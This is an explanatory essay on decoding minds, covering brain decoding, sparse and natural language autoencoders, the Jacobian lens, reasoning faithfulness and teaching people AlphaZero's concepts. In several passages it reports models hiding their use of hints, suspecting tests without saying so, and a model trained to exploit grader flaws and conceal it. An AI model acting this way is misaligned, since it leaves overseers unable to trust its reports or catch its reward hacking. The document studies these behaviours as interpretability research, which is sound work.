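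Decoding words from sensors outside the head is less accurate than decoding them from implants. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* reports 20% accuracy in choosing among 50 words that people perceived, compared with 39.5% in a study that used an implanted electrode. The decoded words often don't form a meaningful sentence.

### What decoding needs from the person

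Horikawa's method also worked when people recalled videos instead of watching them. For the best participants, it identified the recalled video from among 100 nearly 40% of the time. But this required participants' active help. They practised linking each video with a written description, read the description as a cue, then closed their eyes and deliberately replayed the video in their minds. For most of them, accuracy was closer to chance while they were still reading the cue.

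The fMRI signal lags behind brain activity, so the response to the cue may have contributed to the result. *Using data from cue presentations results in grossly overestimating semantic BCI performance* warns of this kind of error in research on brain–computer interfaces (BCIs). Horikawa's map was trained only on responses to videos, so it is less likely to pick up activity from reading a cue. He suggests that a better test would be to decode dreams or wandering thoughts and compare the results with what people report afterwards.

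A decoder also needs a lot of data from its user. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people and found that collecting more data from one person helped more than adding people. This is a problem for people who have trouble producing language, who might benefit most from a decoder. Huth and Tang (2025) note in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* that these people often have trouble understanding language too, so they may be unable to listen to hours of stories.

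Tang and Huth tested a possible solution in an earlier version of that work, *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024). They trained a decoder on other people and transferred it to a new person by aligning everyone's brain responses to the same stories and films. Each moment of a film gives a known pair of responses, one from each of two brains. If the film is silent, the new person doesn't need to understand any language. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes recordings of this kind, with ten hours of stories and one hour of almost wordless film per person.

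Whether such decoders would help people with aphasia depends partly on whether concepts can still be decoded from their brain recordings. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* compared six people with aphasia and eight without. Among those with aphasia, decoding accuracy was not significantly related to severity, but with only six patients the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Across both groups, accuracy correlated closely with the reliability of the recordings.

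Horikawa observes that the need for long recordings from willing participants protects people's privacy for now, but that better alignment between brains could weaken this protection. GeoWarP can already align recordings from different people without information about which responses belong to the same image. On average, only about 3% of candidates were closer than the true match. But those recordings came from eight volunteers who had each completed 30 to 40 scanning sessions, so the results don't show that the method would work with short recordings or unwilling participants.

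## Putting a model's internal states into human words

A network's activations are much easier to record than brain activity, but researchers still have to put them into words. They can split each activation into features and name them, train a second model to describe activations in sentences, or ask the original network to write out its own reasoning.

### Splitting activations into features

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because a network encodes more features than it has units and represents each feature as a direction instead of a single unit. A layer with 2,304 units has only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but many thousands that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, they interfere very little.

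A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each feature and most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction dⱼ by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt activation x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the first term stops the autoencoder from learning features that don't preserve the activation, and the second stops it from using many small strengths for each activation. A larger λ gives shorter but less accurate descriptions. Older methods searched for the best strengths separately for each activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this takes too long for a large language model, so the encoder learns to predict the strengths in one step.

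The features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label describing what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this stage as the slowest and least reliable. Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts which other texts activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average label scored 0.72, and a label about percent signs that mark proportions scored 0.95.

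### How the vocabulary shapes the description

Suppose a layer has two units, and an autoencoder has learned three features: "red" at (1, 0), "round" at (0, 1) and "tomato" at (0.7, 0.7). The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals 2 times "tomato", but it also equals 1.4 times "red" plus 1.4 times "round". Both combinations rebuild the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 2.8 in the second, so the sparsity penalty favors "tomato". An autoencoder without a "tomato" feature would break the same activation into "red" and "round".

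Both descriptions match the activation. The network might use redness and roundness separately and not use the concept of a tomato at all, but the autoencoder would still describe the activation as a tomato because that description is shorter. It would do the same for a red ball that produced the same activation.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that several odd results follow from the autoencoder's training objective alone. For example, no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another particular feature is also active. Human concepts often break this rule. Every lion, for instance, is also an animal. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words starting with "L" that may stay off at the word "lion" because a more specific feature covers it. Someone reading the list of active features might conclude that the model had not represented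 the first letter, when the autoencoder had caused the gap.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that features which always occur together can't be told apart without further assumptions. Quine raised the same problem about rabbits and rabbit parts.

### Whether the features are the model's own

If a model had one natural list of features and autoencoders found it, two training runs should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights, and paired the most similar features across runs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two runs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had 131,000 features.

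Many of the unshared features had good labels. One run found a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a score of 0.87. Its closest partner in the other run seemed to respond to fragments of longer words. Each run may therefore have found part of a larger set, but even after nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Features matched across runs more often in autoencoders trained with the penalty shown above than in a newer type that fixes how many features can be active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls repeatability a "bare minimum" requirement because people use these tools for oversight.

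In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made from about 20 of 3,200 possible features. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice, the fourth design recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct 100 numbers fairly well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right set.

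Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping either the features' directions or the encoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones when labels were used to predict activity (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). The rest of each autoencoder was still trained, and in one version the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. The comparison therefore shows only that the usual tests barely distinguish trained features from partly random ones, not that trained features are random.

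*AxBench* (2025) reported that features also did worse than even simple baselines at *steering*, which means changing a model's activations so that its output involves a chosen concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that this test underrated the method. When they used examples of each concept to select and label the features, steering worked nearly as well as the benchmark's reference method, which trains a small set of extra weights. This is good evidence that features can be used to control a model, but weaker evidence that they can be used to find out what it represents, because someone has to specify the concept first.

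Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest a different role for sparse autoencoders in the title of their 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts" (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). On this view, a feature is a lead to follow up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the items on an autoencoder's list "latents" because researchers still have to establish that they match the model's features. Paulo and Belrose regard the list as a useful way of dividing up activations rather than an inventory of what the model uses, and the evidence so far supports them.

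### Describing activations in sentences

A sentence can express relations that a list of features leaves out. Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts an activation into a prompt that gets a model to describe the activation's content in words. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues train a model to do this. They might, for example, instruct a chatbot to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations during the conversation, and train a second model to answer questions about those activations. They know the right answers from the instruction.

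*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, adds yes-or-no questions to the training, along with practice at predicting the text before or after the activations. Training took about a million examples and, for a model with 8 billion weights, only 10 hours on one graphics processor. The oracle can read activations from fine-tuned versions of the model without further training.

An oracle's answer may not describe anything the model had worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. If someone asks whether a speaker is angry, the oracle may recover the speaker's words and infer the anger from them. The question can also suggest an answer.

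*Natural language autoencoders* need neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One network, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

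‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Both networks start as copies of the model under study, but the verbalizer has not been trained to read activations this way and at first writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read pieces of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both networks on these summaries before training them for reconstruction. After the summaries, the networks scored between 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation and 1 means rebuilding each one perfectly. Reconstruction training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

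The descriptions still depend on a vocabulary, here taken from one model's guesses about how another thinks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. Reconstruction alone also doesn't keep the descriptions readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose, so the two networks were using something like a private code. To check for such codes in the final system, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on what the words mean.

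The descriptions also contain false statements. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about the theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable. But these checks only test what a description says about the text. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe is probably wrong about the model's processing, but nobody can rule out that the model represented dogs.

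*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal more than the text does. Researchers asked the language model Qwen3-8B to guess hidden attributes, such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. With almost all 32 wordings of the question, the model guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The verbalizer sees only activations, so the activations must have contained clues that the model failed to use when asked directly. The result doesn't show that the model uses those clues for anything else.

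### What a model can and can't put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model is able to report. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to an activation h at one layer would change the model's final activations at that point in the text and later. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table J for the layer. The lens then gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score,

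softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the result and W is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activation into predictions. A high score means that the activation tends to make the model say that token sooner or later. The averaging matters because a single prompt would also pick up effects peculiar to that context.

In one test, the researchers gave the model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

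The reportable part of a representation is small. Gurnee and colleagues recorded how Sonnet 4.5 represents various concepts and split each representation into a part made of lens directions, which held 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and replaced one part of that item's representation with the same part of another's. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, adjusted to the same size.

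Some information affects what the model does without passing through this reportable part. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced its lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French when asked about its language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

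Line length is an even clearer case. When the model continued a text with short lines, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing the lens directions for numbers didn't move the line break. When researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and the same change shifted the answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore had the information both times, but put it in a reportable form only when the task required it. Similarly, a skilled typist may find the right key but be unable to say where it is until someone asks her to work it out.

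Completely suppressing the strongest lens directions had little effect on judging a text's sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions, but it reduced accuracy on questions like the one about the spider to almost zero. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models need reportable states for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing, but can't yet predict which tasks require these states. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found the same pattern in two models that reuse their layers several times.

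The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to read out longer expressions. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, which is why Chalmers wanted whole claims and not just active concepts. Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless, either because those layers contain nothing reportable or because the lens can't read them.

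### The model's own written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this can replace a translator for their internal states only if the written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reports the process that produced the answer. If a student copies an answer and then writes a correct proof, the proof is unfaithful because it doesn't describe how she got the answer.

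Researchers often test this with hints. They might add a note to a multiple-choice question saying that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches from B to C, the hint evidently caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites two studies. In the first, by Chen and colleagues (2025), reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1–20% of the cases where they had used it. In the second, by Young (2026), faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models, and how a model had been trained mattered more than its size.

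The studies tested different models, so these figures don't show that models became more faithful in a year. The score can also depend on the program that judges whether an explanation mentions the hint, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports evidence that rewarding only correct answers in training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Faithfulness therefore may not improve on its own as models get better at solving problems.

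Other tests change the reasoning directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If a mistake in an early step leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably didn't rely on that step. One such study found that steps in roughly the last quarter of the reasoning no longer affected the answer.

Writing out steps can still help a model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the lens directions, Sonnet 4.5 kept much more of its ability to solve school maths problems if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. It could apparently write down results that it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. Written reasoning is therefore probably most trustworthy when the model needs it to solve a problem, and least trustworthy when the model already has an answer.

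A model's writing can also leave out something important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of its activations mentioned this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

### Checking a translation

The most direct check is to change the internal state and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally rhymed with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's original activation. The model stopped rhyming with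 "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

This edit might have worked only because it contained the word "mouse". In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions showed a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without mentioning odd numbers. Odd answers increased, and by more than they did after a random change to the activation. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the setup and didn't recur on the public version of the model.

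Researchers can also check a label by using it to predict new cases. The labels "tomato" and "red and round" fit most pictures of tomatoes equally well, but a test on a red ball can distinguish them. Another check is to train a model to hide something and see whether the method finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide this. Automated investigators with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim behind them.

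Finally, researchers can run the same method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a label scores as well there as on the trained network, its score reflects the texts or the method. The test is demanding because untrained language models already keep similar texts close together, as Usama and Chang's comparison suggests. A feature that responds to legal documents could therefore appear in an untrained network, and an accurate label for it would not be evidence that the trained network had learned a concept of law.

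## Teaching people concepts that only the machine has

A label works only if people already have the concept it names. In 2017, OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a network unit whose activity roughly followed how positive or negative a sentence was. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that such a name encourages people to assume the network judges sentiment as they do, although the two notions probably differ in ways nobody has worked out.

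Misleading labels matter most when a system outperforms people, because its advantage may lie in what the label leaves out. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol surprised expert players. According to Hewitt and colleagues, nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

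They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations of the game and picks the most promising. The researchers compared the continuation it picked with a worse one, and looked for a direction v that minimises

Σ |vᵢ|, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the better and the worse continuation. (A list of zeros would satisfy this as written, so a usable version also needs a minimum margin.) Minimising the sum keeps the direction simple. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also added worse continuations that branch off at later moves, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident.

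Many of the resulting directions represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find more advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They then applied two filters.

The filter for teachability used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the researchers collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They chose a student whose best move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more after training on a concept's own positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

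The novelty filter kept a concept only if the researchers could rebuild its direction more accurately from the activations for positions in AlphaZero's games than from those for positions in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

The novelty filter measures what people play, which can differ from what they understand. A grandmaster might know an idea that rarely comes up in human games. Schut and colleagues accept that the concepts they found often combine familiar ideas, and that the novelty may lie in when and how AlphaZero combines them.

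One of their puzzles illustrates this. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster missed this plan.

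### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

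| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct solutions rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the teaching had no effect and each of the 10 changes was equally likely to be up or down, the chance of at least 8 improvements would be about 5%.

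Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given how many concepts improved and how many got worse, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

The study also had no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or only that the answer to these puzzles was often a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, but think it less likely with such experienced players because they routinely look for unusual ideas. They could have tested it as they did with the AI students, by showing some grandmasters solutions to random positions from AlphaZero's games. If those players had improved just as much, the specific concepts would not explain the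 gain.

The study is reasonable evidence that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's choices by studying a few examples. It can't show how long the improvement lasts, whether it helps in real games, or whether weaker players could learn the same things. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

Teaching by example avoids misleading labels but makes the concepts hard to discuss. The researchers tried to describe some of them by measuring how they relate to known concepts. The concept behind the bishop puzzle, for instance, is linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. The researchers warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept.

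### Coining a word and asking the model to define it

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving new words, or *neologisms*, to concepts that only the machine has. A new word reminds people that they don't yet know exactly what it means. They can also combine it with words they already have, as English speakers made "houseboat" from "house". Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description in existing words may work instead, but point out how awkward conversation would be if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one.

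Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only that token's embedding. The model therefore behaves as before when nobody uses the word. In one test, a model asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Using a new word trained to mean something like "varied" raised this chance considerably.

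The researchers also trained a word to stand for the model's own idea of a good answer, using pairs of answers that the model had scored high and low. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, the model refused on safety grounds. This revealed a little about the model's standards, since it had often given refusals its lowest scores. The word had only a modest effect on scores, which averaged 3.8 out of 5 for answers requested as extremely good and 3.2 for those requested as extremely not good.

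In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model what the new words it had learned meant. They trained a separate word for each of seven kinds of answer, such as short or flattering ones, using 2,100 examples per word. Each example contained a request for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank but no definition. The researchers then asked the model for synonyms and asked it a dozen open questions, and a second model summarised the replies as a description.

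A model can easily invent a definition, so the test replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much each synonym or description closed the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
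| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked well, but the one for frequent use of "like" mostly failed, and individual synonyms were much weaker. Some synonyms may reflect how the training began. The new words for wrong answers, frequent "like" and flattery started with the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for them included "solitary", "lone" and "unique".

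A description can also produce the right effect without conveying the right idea. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, perhaps by replying with a random word or a string of characters. It produced even more wrongness than the training examples, but a person reading it would expect gibberish rather than ordinary mistakes.

In an earlier, informal test, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for its word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and reduced a different model's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, because it makes these models answer more briefly but doesn't suggest brevity to people. A word can therefore pass a test of whether it changes a model's behaviour without teaching people anything about the concept.

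People chose all seven kinds of answer in advance, so these tests mainly show whether a model can describe concepts that people already have. A harder test used answers to which another model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. With the new word, the model produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers gave it five examples instead. The word was useful for controlling the model, but the test didn't measure whether it helped anyone understand why Gemini assigns some answers a higher probability.

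### A model that teaches

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model takes the initiative in a conversation to help the user understand the model. As they talk, the model infers what the user knows and misunderstands and adapts its explanations accordingly, much as a good chess teacher chooses each lesson based on what the pupil already knows.

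Their example is an imagined chess tutor with AlphaZero's skill and the ability to talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, introduce a concept under an invented name, and design puzzles just beyond what she can solve alone. She could also ask questions, which the four grandmasters couldn't do. Schut and colleagues suggest similarly improving their study by letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies.

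Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour and that the method relies on the model to cooperate. For high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive, they think inspecting its internals may be more suitable. The model's picture of the user could change its behaviour in unwanted ways. A tutor that knows what a user finds convincing could also give her explanations that satisfy her without being accurate, much as a human simulator gives the answers that people would believe.

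Evaluation is also difficult. The user's replies determine what the model says next, so two people may have quite different lessons, which makes their results hard to compare. Language models could stand in for users. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses them to judge how interpretable other models are, but acknowledges that it is unclear how well such tests measure what people would understand. Testing people on new problems, as Schut and colleagues did, is slower but measures learning directly.

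### Concepts that people may be unable to learn

People might be unable to learn some concepts, however well they are taught. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argues from evolution that this is likely. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour the least intelligence a species needs to survive. If a full account of reality requires an ability that neither helped our ancestors nor arose as a by-product of one that did, people probably lack it.

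Wolpert also argues statistically that humans are unlikely to be able to understand all of reality. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none could understand everything in human science, let alone all of reality. Under Laplace's law of succession, if all n cases observed so far have a property, the next case has it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception would be about one in a billion.

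Wolpert calls this argument crude. The same rule would wrongly put the chance that humans can do calculus at one in a billion, because no other species can do it. The rule treats humans as just another species, although we know they are unusual in the relevant way.

The argument from evolution is better, but Wolpert himself raises a difficulty for it. People can do particle physics, an ability that didn't help their ancestors survive. If that ability is a by-product of useful ones, we can't infer the limits of human thought from how much energy brains use. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that evolution happened to give people every concept they could ever need.

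The philosopher Colin McGinn defined such a limit more exactly in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand that thing. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may grasp things that a rat can't, and a person things that a monkey can't. McGinn thought people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. No amount of effort can overcome closure, so people clearly aren't closed to a concept that a grandmaster can learn from four puzzles.

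One reply is that McGinn's comparison underestimates what people can do with writing, tools and other people. Few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who knows the method can do it on paper. Instruments detect things that no one can see, and a team can design an aircraft that none of its members fully understands. Wolpert accepts that culture and technology have greatly extended people's original abilities, and that each extension helps produce the next.

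This reply works well if the obstacle is memory, time or the amount of detail, but less well if people can't form the concept at all. A pencil wouldn't help a monkey understand electrons. Division of labour has a similar weakness. The aircraft team succeeds because each member can explain her part to the others in simplified terms, but a machine's concept might not divide into parts that anyone can understand.

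Nobody can prove that people will never learn a particular concept, because failure so far may only mean that nobody has found the right examples or notation. But people can at least notice that they are missing something, for instance when a program keeps winning with moves they can't explain, whereas a monkey has no such evidence that it is missing the concept of an electron.

### Verifying, using and understanding

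People can benefit from a result they don't understand, and sometimes they can also be sure it is correct. In 2016, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number from 1 upwards can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825.

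Anyone with a list of the colours can easily verify the possible part by checking each set of three. To prove the impossible part, a computer had to rule out every way of colouring 7,825 numbers, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. At the 10 bits per second that people can take in, reading it would take about five million years.

A separate program checked the proof, and people can examine the checker's rules instead of the proof. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the result in further work. But ruling out an enormous number of cases doesn't explain why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825. Someone who understood why might be able to say what happens with three colours without another search through cases.

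A machine-written proof could be short and contain an idea that people can learn. Checking a proof still requires some human understanding. A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes a statement in a formal language, so a person has to make sure that this statement means what she intended, which is also a translation problem.

The same distinctions apply outside mathematics. A chess player can memorise one of AlphaZero's moves and win with it, and a computer can check that the move is strong by playing on from it. But to find a similar move in a new position, she needs to understand something of the idea behind it. A clinical trial can show that a treatment designed by a machine works for the patients in the trial, but a doctor whose patient differs from those in the trial needs some idea of why the treatment works to judge whether it will help.

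## What it would take for a machine to understand a human mind

Understanding a person can mean any of four things: predicting what they will do, such as whether a frightened patient will take a good treatment; explaining it by their beliefs and desires; simulating the thinking behind it; or knowing what their experience is like. A machine could do some of these without the others.

### One widow, four kinds of understanding

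Suppose a widow calls her late husband's phone every Sunday evening. A program could predict next Sunday's call from the last ten without representing her as wanting anything.

Her neighbour can explain the calls because he knows that she believes her husband is dead and that she wants to hear his voice on the recorded greeting. Psychologists call this ability to attribute beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. It lets the neighbour predict behaviour that departs from the pattern of past calls. If the company deletes the greeting, he will expect her to stop ringing, while a program that only extends the pattern will predict another call on Sunday. But the program may predict the time of her calls better than he can.

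Beliefs and desires don't explain everything she does. One morning she puts out two cups for tea, although she knows her husband is dead and doesn't want a second cup. A simulation of her thinking would have to reproduce the steps that led to this, including how an old habit takes over when she is tired. It would then make the same slips under the same conditions. In Marr's terms, it would match her procedure as well as her behaviour.

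None of this requires knowing what her grief is like, and having had a similar experience doesn't guarantee good predictions. Her brother, whose own wife died, may know quite well what her grief is like, but the calls may still surprise him because he can't bear to hear his wife's voice.

The philosopher Herbert Feigl described a more extreme case in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*. In it, a Martian without compassion or piety watches people commemorate an armistice. Feigl assumed that the Martian could predict and explain everything they did and said, but argued that it would still lack the empathy that depends on having had such feelings. His example shows that prediction and empathy are different things, but not that anyone could predict people perfectly without empathy, because he assumed the perfect prediction.

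### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, gave a reason to think that some experiences are out of reach for some minds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature.
2. Bats have conscious experience, but they perceive the world mainly by sonar, which works differently from any human sense.
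3. People can imagine other experiences only with material from their own.
4. To form an idea of an experience, one has to take up the point of view of the creature that has it.
5. Therefore, people can form only a sketchy idea of what it is like to be a bat.

Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth learns, at most, what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thought that studying the bat's brain wouldn't tell him either, because scientists with quite different senses could learn the same facts about the brain. A description that can be understood from any point of view leaves out the bat's point of view. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how experience could be physical, not that it is non-physical.

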